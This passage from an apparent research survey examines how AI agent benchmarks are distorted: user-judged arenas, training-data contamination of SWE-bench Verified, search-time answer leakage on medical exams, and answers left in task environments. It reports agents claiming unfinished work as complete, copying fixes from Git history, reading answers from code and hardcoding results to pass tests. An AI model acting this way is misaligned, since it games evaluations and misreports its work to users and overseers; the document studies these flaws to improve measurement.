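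Arena dispenses with the second attempt. It assigns models to sessions at random, so differences in the average outcomes should come from the models and not from their users. It then combines five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent carries out corrections to the user's satisfaction;
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command;
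- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist.

This scales to hundreds of thousands of tasks because users provide the feedback in the course of their own work. But the first three signals depend on what the user notices. Arena reports that agents occasionally leave part of a job undone and present it as complete. A user who believes the agent may well approve the result, which gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Similarly, someone who asks for a financial analysis because they can't do one themselves is unlikely to notice an error in it.

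The alternative is to keep only requests that a grader can check, or to rewrite requests until a grader can check them, as Jang and colleagues did. But this changes the sample, since a large share of users' requests are open-ended.

### Consent and privacy

Real sessions can contain passwords, medical details, an employer's code or messages from other people. The user may consent to publishing those messages, but the people who sent them haven't.

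Wang and colleagues obtained consent from all participants beforehand and removed submissions with personal content before releasing the data. Kovuru and Jannu would check that each user's consent to publication is current, and remove personal data before turning a failed attempt into a training environment. Cursor draws its tasks from its own staff, so it doesn't have to publish or read through customers' sessions for the test. Jang and colleagues replaced the real users with a fictional one.

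These precautions limit which tasks a benchmark can include. People who know that strangers will see a task are unlikely to open their bank account for it. Wang and colleagues also left out websites that need a login from their ready-made desktops, so their users' tasks may include few of the personal errands that interested Jang and colleagues. Removing personal details can also make a task impossible, for example if the agent needs a name to find the right email.

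### Who the users are

"Real users" are usually the people who were easiest to reach. Of the 1,058 participants in *Computer Agent Arena*, 821 were paid workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. Wang and colleagues selected those workers for their experience with tools such as ChatGPT. Someone paid to submit a task may have no real task to do and have to invent one, much as an expert author does, but with less knowledge of the subject.

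The instructions to participants also shape the tasks. *BrowserArena* (2025), a similar comparison of web agents, asked Prolific users for tasks that involve clicking through websites and told them to avoid questions that a search page or chatbot could answer. These instructions make sense for testing web agents, but the tasks can't be used to measure how often people want an agent to click through websites.

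Unpaid users select themselves. OpenClaw's Discord presumably attracts enthusiasts, and Arena draws people who seek out a site to compare AI models. Code writing was the largest category in Arena's week of tasks, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. Those shares reflect what Arena's users wanted, which may differ a good deal from what an accounting firm needs.

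People also tend to ask for what they think an agent can do. Cursor observed that its developers increasingly gave agents long-running commands and data analysis as the agents improved. Tasks collected two years earlier would have contained less of this work, even though developers were already doing it themselves. Live requests therefore reflect current use of agents well, but they under-represent work that nobody yet trusts an agent with.

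## How much exposure in training raises agents' scores

A model can have seen a task in training without scoring higher as a result. In the probes that OpenAI published in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the username task from Django when given only the task's identifier. Its version kept the original `^` at the start of the pattern, as the accepted fix did, whereas the bug report had proposed `\A`, so the model had probably seen the fix itself. Exposure is close to certain here, but it probably adds nothing to the score, because the bug report contains nearly the whole answer and a capable agent could solve the task without ever having seen it.

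A model can also fail a task after seeing its fix in training. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked at 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all ten leading systems failed, even though the fixes were probably in the models' training data. In 16 of them, the main problem was finding the faulty code. For example, one fix changes a single line in a Django function that handles time zones, but the model edited a different function.

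The effect of contamination is the difference between a model's score and the score it would have had without the tasks in its training data. Nobody can observe the second score for a finished model, so researchers substitute something they can observe. Their methods differ mainly in how good that substitute is.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to check for exposure is to search the training data for the task. An exact search misses copies with small changes in wording, so researchers often compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The title of Grosse's report, "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames", contains five runs of two words. A web page headed "Django's UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames" contains the same five plus one more. The overlap is the number of shared runs divided by the number of different runs in both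 texts together, here 5/6, or 0.83. A page headed "UsernameValidator allows trailing newlines" describes the same bug, but it shares only two of its three runs with the title, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 programming benchmarks with the published training data of StarCoder, an open model for code. Software flagged pairs with an overlap above 0.7 in their two-word sequences, and two annotators judged each pair. They confirmed matches for 8.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench and 10.6% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

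Wu and colleagues report far more exposure, with 78.9% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified present in The Stack v2, a newer public collection of code. The two studies used different collections, but their different methods probably explain more of the gap. Wu and colleagues looked for the fixes themselves. A comparison of whole texts can easily miss a two-line fix in a long file, because the fix hardly changes the overlap. The 78.9% figure is more relevant, since a model trained on the corrected file has had the solution in its training data.

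Neither figure shows an effect on agents' scores. Zhou and colleagues measured an effect only on APPS, a set of self-contained programming problems, where StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked problems and 0.9% of the others. Many of the leaked problems came from public collections of solutions to interview exercises. Those problems may be of an easier or more familiar kind, which the comparison doesn't control for.

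### Comparing exposed and unexposed fixes

Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Wu and colleagues worked out which fixes a model had probably seen. They first tested whether a project was in the training data at all. They gave the model the beginning of a code snippet that recurs in the project and checked whether it could supply a rare word that the context doesn't give away. If a model guesses such words with probability P₀ in projects it has never seen, the probability of at least k correct answers in n attempts is

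p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

For example, if the chance of guessing a word correctly (P₀) is 0.08, a model should get about 8 of 100 words right by guessing. The probability of guessing 20 or more correctly is about 0.0001, so that result would be strong evidence that the project was in the training data. Every closed model in the study scored high enough to pass this test for all the projects in SWE-bench Verified.

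They then counted a task as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models whose training data they could inspect, the whole procedure separated contaminated from clean tasks well.

Removing the contaminated tasks lowered the scores of the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values. The top system, built on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, went from 78.8% on all 500 tasks to 74.7% on the 174 clean ones. Older models' scores fell more. GPT-4 went from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative fall of 42.5%.

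But the clean tasks are also harder. Tasks that take a person one to four hours make up 14.4% of the 174 clean tasks and 8.4% of the full set. If the Doubao-Seed system had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, the harder mix alone would have lowered its score to 76.3%, which accounts for 2.5 of the 4.1 points it lost. The same calculation for each of the ten systems leaves about two to five points of the loss unexplained.

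Even this remainder may not all come from exposure. Most of the clean tasks are clean because developers later removed or rewrote the fix, and code that people keep rewriting may be harder to repair. Older copies of the project may also still contain the fix, so a model could have been trained on the fixes for some "clean" tasks. Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores fall by more than 20% in relative terms on the one-to-four-hour tasks, but at most 25 of those tasks are clean. The Doubao-Seed system solved nine of 25, about two fewer than its original rate would predict.

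### Memory probes

Other researchers ask models directly what they remember. OpenAI began looking for contamination in its own models after cases such as GPT-5.2's success on 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these tasks, django__django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning and placed it in Django 4.1 or 4.2, which OpenAI traced to Django's release notes. Memory very likely turned a failure into a success here, because the agent couldn't get the parameter from the instruction.

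The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of how much contamination raised the score but doesn't measure it. OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of the tasks, and the model may have solved some of the others by happening to choose the right name. Memory may also have helped with tasks whose tests were fair, which would add to the effect.

To look for exposure more broadly, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the set. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, fix and tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change that model's instructions or write the opening words of its reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much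 to the other model.

All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many, so the probes establish that exposure occurred without showing how common it was. The published examples also differ in what they would be worth to an agent:

- GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password, a detail the hint didn't mention.
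- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. But the fix deletes those lines, so every agent already has them in the code it starts with. Remembering them could save a search but wouldn't supply a missing answer.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, the best result on 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including pandas and PyTorch, was 53%. On the SWE-bench Verified issues that didn't mention a file path, o3 was still right 70% of the time.

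Remembering the right file could help an agent considerably. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one file, and GPT-5 opened a single file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. But agents can search the code, so a model that doesn't remember the right file can often find it with a few more commands. A model could also do well on the probe through ordinary knowledge of a project, just as an experienced Django developer could name the right file for many issues without having seen them before. Liang and colleagues also don't give the size of the seven other projects, which may have more files to choose from.

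In a second probe, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix changes and asked models to rewrite them. They measured the share of five-token sequences that matched the corrected code. Claude 4 Opus matched 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but only 18.2% on more recent issues from the same projects. Using the same projects makes this comparison more informative. However, most of a function is usually the same before and after a fix, and much of the match therefore reflects general knowledge of the code. The models' output was only a few percentage points closer to one version of the code than to the other.

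A third probe gave models the lines just before each change and asked them to write what came next. Depending on the model, the output exactly matched at least one changed section in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. This probe had no comparison group, and about a third of the tasks need a change of only one or two lines, which a model could sometimes guess.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) rescores models on question benchmarks by counting every problem they remember as a wrong answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, together with their solutions. Without credit for those problems, its score drops from 100% to 3.66%. The model would surely have solved some of them anyway, so 3.66% is the least it could have scored without exposure, and the drop doesn't measure how much exposure raised its score.

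### Comparisons by date and access

If remembering tasks from training raises scores, agents should do worse on tasks that appeared after their training cutoff. In the first SWE-bench-Live results, from May 2025, Zhang and colleagues report that the best system solved 19.25% of the benchmark's newer tasks, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified in a matching run. But the newer tasks come from other projects, and nobody screened them by hand, so some of that gap probably reflects broken or harder tasks.

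A comparison within SWE-bench-Live avoids part of this problem. The best system solved 22.96% of the new tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects are generally smaller and simpler. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are tuned to the SWE-bench projects. Judging from the overall score, only about a tenth of the tasks came from those projects, so the margin of error on the 22.96% is around seven points, and the four-point gap could easily be chance.

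Task difficulty also changes from month to month. Llama 3.3, for example, scored higher on the later SWE-rebench tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if it remembered the earlier ones better. Badertdinov and colleagues also compared models' scores on the newer tasks with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, but that comparison likewise doesn't separate the effect of date from the effect of which projects were chosen.

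Issue dates within SWE-bench no longer separate seen tasks from unseen ones, because nearly all current models have training cutoffs later than most of the tasks. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench finding that a task's difficulty doesn't depend on when its issue was resolved as a reason to play down contamination. That finding dates from 2023, when models solved so few tasks of any age that a memory effect was hard to see.

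Comparing scores on public and private code has similar problems. A model can't have memorised the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro's private start-up code from the web, but that code probably also differs from established open-source projects in its documentation and conventions, and either difference could change the score. METR's comparison of its public and private tasks depended heavily on a few of them.

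The best-known comparison of this kind is between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one leaderboard entry and at most 41.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks in the results Deng and colleagues published. The 30-point gap may reflect both contamination and task difficulty. OpenAI's probes found more memorised material from SWE-bench Verified, but Deng and colleagues also deliberately chose longer tasks for SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects, and people rated 455 of its 500 tasks as taking less than an hour.

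Difficulty alone can produce a larger gap. In the leaderboard results that Wu and colleagues analysed, one GPT-5 system solved 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take under 15 minutes and 33% of those that take one to four hours. Both groups of tasks come from the same public projects, so exposure is unlikely to explain much of the 52-point difference.

### Rewriting the code around a task

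A better test would keep the task the same and remove only what the model might remember. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closest to this with a system called SchrodingerRepo. It changes how a project looks to the agent while keeping what the code does, including the bug. The changes have four levels:

- **Level 1** rewords the issue. A language model paraphrases it and removes inessential details, a second model checks that nothing important is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
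- **Level 2** renames the project's own folders, files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and the other names containing "Query" would then contain "Ledger". Python's built-in functions and outside libraries keep their names.
- **Level 3** changes the order of functions and classes within a file, as far as the code allows.
- **Level 4** rewrites the code near the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

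At level 2, the original code stays in place. Software translates names as the agent reads files, and translates the agent's commands back before running them. For levels 3 and 4, Chen and colleagues kept a rewritten version only if the tests for older behaviour still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 tasks at each level. Each task had three versions with different random seeds, and the published scores are averages across the three.

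Before testing any agents, Chen and colleagues measured how much models could recall about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them to the model in rounds, starting with the task's identifier and a few general facts. The model couldn't see the code. After each round, the experts checked whether its reply contained correct details they had not yet revealed. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed some evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests.

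The 65% includes tasks for which the model only named the affected file or function, which it could also do from good general knowledge of the project. The 18% is better evidence that models have seen the solutions. Running the same procedure on newer tasks would have shown how often a model gets such details right without exposure, but no such run is reported.

The agents then attempted the original and rewritten tasks.

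| Model and tasks | Original | All four levels | Fall in points | Fall with level 2 alone | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 | 20.5 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 | 11.3 → 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 46.2 → 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 selected tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | Not tested | 51.0 → 92.4 |
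| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.27% | 17.27% | 0 | Not tested | 15.8 → 17.1 |

Gemini's result isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. The scores of the models that attempted all 500 tasks fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

Renaming had the largest effect of any single level for all three models tested. Rewording the issue didn't change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points. Agents therefore don't seem to depend on recognising the exact text of an issue, though they may still recognise a paraphrase.

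The agents also needed more steps, and at least 81.6% of the additional actions went into exploring the code rather than editing or testing it. In the task django__django-11999, the bug is that Django overwrites a method the user has defined. With the original names, the agent searched for a familiar phrase, found the right file almost at once and finished in 37 actions. It took 217 actions to produce the same fix when the names were changed. Familiarity can therefore save a lot of work without changing the result. It would affect scores more in a test with a tight limit on cost or steps, because an agent that had to search for longer might reach the limit before finishing.

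### An estimate and its weaknesses

The rewriting could lower scores simply because it makes the code harder to work with. That is why Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all newer than the model. It could not have memorised these, so any fall would have to come from the rewriting itself. Subtracting that fall from the one on SWE-bench Verified gives an estimate of how much the model gains from prior exposure:

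(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points.

By this estimate, about a quarter of GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified comes from exposure. The other three models have no such estimate because they didn't attempt the newer tasks.

The sample of newer tasks is small, with 19 successes on 110 tasks (17.27%). If the results on the original and rewritten tasks were independent, the 11.2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true effect could be from zero to more than 20 points. The actual margin is probably smaller, because the model attempted the same tasks in both forms and the rewritten scores average several runs. Calculating it would require the number of tasks whose result changed, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

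A drop is also harder to detect when the score is already low. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified after the rewriting. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five of its 19 successes. A few results can change by chance from one run to the next, so an unchanged score isn't strong evidence that the rewriting left the tasks no harder. The 19 successes may also be mostly easy tasks that an agent can solve whatever the names are.

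The two sets of tasks also come from different projects. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 large, well-known projects, and SWE-rebench on a much wider range. Renaming everything may hurt performance more in a codebase the size of Django's than in a small one, even for a model that has never seen either. The number of actions rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the newer tasks, which fits both this explanation and Chen and colleagues' own, that the model lost more on code it knew better. Newer issues from the same 12 projects, like those Liang and colleagues collected, would make a better control.

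The largest difficulty is that SchrodingerRepo removes two kinds of knowledge at once. A model may have memorised the fix for a particular issue, which is contamination. It may also have learned how Django is organised and what its classes do, which would help with a new Django issue too. A human Django developer would also work more slowly if somebody renamed every class. The newer tasks don't separate the two kinds of knowledge, because the training data probably contained less of both the fixes and the projects.

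There are signs that general familiarity with a project accounts for much of the effect. Chen and colleagues also tested agents on questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, where GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 after the rewriting. Nearly all of the fall came from renaming. But names also carry meaning, so `LedgerSuite` is a worse guide to code that handles database queries than `QuerySet` is, even for a reader who has never heard of Django. Wu and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed fixes within the same 12 projects, which left only two to five points unexplained. The two studies tested different models, but a smaller effect would be expected if the agent keeps its knowledge of the project and loses only its knowledge of the fix.

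Two other features of the method could make the estimate too low. An agent that has memorised the logic of a fix may still find where it belongs after the names have changed. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues applied levels 3 and 4 only to the files that the correct fix changes, so the rewritten code may differ in style from the rest of the project and reveal where the bug is.

Exposure in training probably adds several points to agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, and remembering particular fixes probably accounts for fewer than ten points. That is too little to explain how agents went from solving a fifth of the tasks to solving most of them. But it is enough to reverse the ranking of two models a few points apart, if one has had more exposure than the other.

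### Adding test items to training on purpose

An experiment could settle the question by training two otherwise identical models, one with the test items and one without. Researchers have done this several times with question benchmarks:

- *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.27%, compared with 42.47% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A third version, with 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test items, reached 61.18%.
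- *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) contaminated ten models with five benchmarks in two ways. One mixed the test items with 20,000 other examples and used them once, as might happen through carelessness. The other trained on the test items alone, three times over, as a cheating developer might.
- *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks much earlier, during the main phase of training. The benefit grew with the number of repetitions and faded as the model trained on other text. For questions repeated 144 times, some benefit remained even after a long period of further training.

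The last result suggests that exposure is a matter of degree. A fix in Django appears in many copies of the project online, while a fix in a little-known project may appear only once or twice. Memory should therefore raise scores more on a benchmark based on popular software than on one based on less popular software, even if the training data contains every fix in both.

Light exposure can also be almost impossible to detect. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests on models whose developers had put one set of test questions into the training data once and another set twice. Every detection method was little better than chance at identifying which questions the models had seen. A negative result from a memory probe is therefore weak evidence that a task was absent from the training data.

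*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination raised scores but seldom changed how models ranked. It examined 47 public models and 74 versions of Llama 2 that researchers had trained under known conditions, some on leaked test questions and others on legitimate practice questions. One exception is ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which fell from first to last among the four models tested when *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave no credit for memorised questions.

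None of these experiments used agent tasks, and it appears that no other published experiment has. The results may not carry over to agents, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by remembering a single letter. An agent that remembers a fix still has to find the right place in the code, apply the change and avoid breaking anything else. The leading systems failed at these steps on many of the fixes they had probably seen.

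*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt for agents. It continues the training of a small model on ordinary text mixed with 200 questions from a benchmark, and holds back another 200 for comparison. With agent tasks, researchers could train an open coding model on the fixes for a random half of a new set and compare its results on the two halves. Random assignment would make the halves similar in difficulty and in the projects they cover, unlike the groups in the comparisons by date or access. The model in that study has only 160 million parameters, and the Qwen and Llama 2 models in the other experiments have 7 billion. Models of these sizes may solve too few agent tasks for the difference to show, and the cost of training a larger one is a likely obstacle.

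### Evidence from other kinds of task

Nearly all of this evidence concerns bug fixes from public repositories. Models are exposed to tasks written for a benchmark mainly after its release, and there are early signs of this with Terminal-Bench, which *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) lists among the benchmarks whose tasks people write directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules found only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

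One of these tasks is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When researchers asked the newer model to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges that the hidden tests allow for all four voices, although the task's instruction doesn't mention any ranges. Music textbooks also give typical ranges, so this example could partly reflect ordinary knowledge. A language model did the counting, and the researchers did not compare pass rates with and without a remembered rule. Remembering a rule may even lower a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which the model kept following a remembered rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it.

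The same paper repeats the test on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of original programming tasks. When researchers slightly changed the requirements or the starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. These falls are as large as those in SchrodingerRepo, but this test had no unseen tasks for comparison, so it can't show whether the changes also made the tasks harder.

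No comparable measurement exists for tasks based on tutorials. Knowing a program's layout probably matters more for these tasks than remembering a particular answer, because a manual teaches procedures that apply to many tasks. A test like SchrodingerRepo could measure how much an agent depends on that knowledge by renaming and rearranging the program's menus. But a drop in the agent's score would mostly reflect its reliance on knowledge it was supposed to learn.

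Among benchmarks built from requests in private sessions, the one documented case of exposure is Grok 4.5's on CursorBench. Cursor could not say how much the exposure had raised the model's score, and outsiders can't run any of these methods on CursorBench without access to its tasks and code.

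## Answers that agents find while being tested

An agent can find an answer during a test even if its model never saw that answer in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening with a medical exam question. The agent was working towards an answer when it opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contained the same question and its solution. It then abandoned its own reasoning and adopted the answer on the page.

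Using recent tasks or a model with an early training cutoff doesn't stop an agent from finding answers that are online on the day of the test. For tasks from public code, the answers are often easy to find. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report 40 web searches they ran in August 2026 about 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 35 of the searches, the top ten results included a page linked to the task. Seven searches led directly to the solution, 23 led to part of it and 10 led to none of it. These results show what an agent could find on one search service, but they don't show that any agent had done so.

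### Three grades of leakage

Han, Mankikar and colleagues published the first formal study of the problem in 2025, under the title *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They detected it by checking whether agents' searches returned pages from Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues consider this too coarse, because answers also appear on forums and exam-preparation sites, and because a dataset's page doesn't always show the answers. They distinguish three grades:

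- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts such material. The agent has not opened the page yet.
- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

Each grade has its own detector. The first compares web addresses with a list of patterns, including dataset names, GitHub and flashcard sites. Some patterns, such as the words "question" and "test", are so broad that an ordinary page about a blood test could match. The second finds the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length.

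For the third, a language model judges whether the page repeats long stretches of the question word for word and pairs them with the correct answer. A similar case about a patient of a different age doesn't count. People who checked the answer leaks this detector flagged in MedQA confirmed about 95% of them. On 160 questions from another set, Medbullets, every flag was correct and the detector found 83.3% of the leaks people had found. The 83.3% is based on very few cases, since the whole Medbullets set produced only ten flags.

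### Six sets of medical questions

Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, which also employs some of the researchers. The agent searches the web repeatedly before answering, and its logs record every search and every page it opens. The 6,803 questions came from six sets, including MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, from Indian postgraduate entrance exams. Another set, HLE-149, contains checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. These are exam questions rather than practical tasks, but the agent searches for answers as it would for a longer job.

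In the table, "benchmark address" means the first detector found a match in the search results. The last two columns split the questions by whether it found one.

| Question set | Questions | Explicit answer leaked | Score without web search | Score with web search | With search, benchmark address appeared | With search, no such address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
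| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 90.2% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 45.0% | 37.6% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 29.2% | 20.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 80.0% | 74.4% |

The agent found explicit answers to 507 of the MedMCQA questions, nearly a quarter of the set, and got about 95% of those questions right. MedMCQA dates from 2022, so exam-preparation sites have had years to copy its questions. Newer sets also leaked, but less. Some MedXpertQA questions, for example, appear in a research paper that anyone can download.

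The paper's main result is that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches the figures for HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without a benchmark address in the results. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2.0 points to its score. The 8.4-point gap between questions with and without a benchmark address also has a margin of error of about 14 points, because both groups are small.

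MedMCQA gives a better estimate because it has far more leaked answers. Leaving out the 507 questions lowers the agent's score from 87% to about 85%. Alternatively, if the agent would have answered those questions at its no-search rate of 72.5%, the leaked answers added

0.243 × (94.9 − 72.5) ≈ 5.4 points.

That figure is probably too high, because ordinary searching would have helped with some of the same questions. Either way, leaked answers account for less than half of the 15 points the agent gained from web search on this set.

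### Why leaked questions may be harder or easier

All of these comparisons assume that questions with and without leaks are equally difficult. The MedQA results suggest otherwise, because the agent got 88.0% correct when a benchmark address appeared and 92.8% when none did. This is probably because hard questions make it search more, and each search is another chance for such an address to appear. The agent did worst when it found the question without the answer, scoring 61.7% on 115 such questions in MedMCQA, perhaps because it searched for the exact wording mainly when it was stuck.

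The bias can also go the other way. Leaked questions may be easier than the rest, because a question that many websites have copied may be a standard one that the model already knows.

Tracking each question from turn to turn avoids much of this problem. In MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19.3% of the time on the turn when it found an explicit answer, and 79.5% of the time one turn later. In MedQA, the figure rose from 7.7% to 89.7%. The starting figures are low partly because the scoring counts a turn as wrong if the agent hasn't yet proposed an answer.

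Wang and colleagues also used a model from medical statistics that estimates how quickly an event happens:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃).

h(t) is the rate at which agents that have not yet reached the correct answer reach it at turn t, and h₀(t) is that rate without any leak. Each x represents one grade of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 when a leak of that grade occurs. An explicit answer multiplied the rate by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the question set. After a benchmark address appeared, the rate was lower on five of the six sets, which again fits with hard questions causing more searches.

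How much an agent benefits from finding answers also depends on what it already knows. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so this exposure could add little. A high leakage rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a score is inflated.

### Answers left in the environment

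An agent without web access can still find the answer if it is among the files it starts with. A code-repair task sets the project's files back to the commit before the fix, but this doesn't delete the later commits, including the fix, from the Git history. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, that benchmark's original set-up left the full history available to the agent.

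In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, The Decoder reports. The data company Datacurve also found the solution in the benchmark's environment, according to VentureBeat's description of its audit. Datacurve used a separate verdict, "CHEATED", for agents that passed by reading the answer, and found Claude models doing so. Datacurve had an interest in the result, since it makes DeepSWE, the test that replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index, but the Center for AI Safety confirmed that the environment contained the commit history.

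When DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The shift doesn't show how much the leak had affected scores, because DeepSWE has different tasks and SWE-Bench Pro also had many broken ones. The index has since changed again, and the three tests now listed in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* include neither benchmark.

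SWE-bench Verified had the same kind of leak. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found agents that had accessed later commits and applied the human developer's fix word for word.

Agents have also found answers in CORE-Bench, whose tasks come from published papers and their code. One task asks the agent to run three programs and report the label of the orange line in the resulting chart. GPT-5.4 read the label in the program that draws the chart and never ran the analysis. A paper's published files often include its results, so benchmark makers who build tasks from them have to find and remove every copy of the answer.

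### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contained

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) provides a large public collection of agent logs, from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000. The systematic review of shortcuts covered only 1,634 transcripts (7.5%), from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench. A language model searched these transcripts, and the researchers then checked some of its findings by hand. They also reviewed logs from τ-bench's airline tasks.

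AssistantBench tests agents on errands that require a lot of web searching. In eight documented cases, an agent came across the correct answer, either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper on a preprint site. On the other two benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests, which is guessing rather than leakage.

The official τ-bench software included an agent with worked examples in its prompt, and some of those examples were test items. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this from the logs only after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded that agent's results.

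Yang and colleagues later audited nine of the leaderboard's set-ups for three routes by which answers could reach an agent: training, web retrieval, and leaks through prompts, examples or grading software. They used a strict standard, rating a route as closed only if they had complete evidence that it was, and none of the 27 combinations of set-up and route met it. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the benchmark's or agent's own software.

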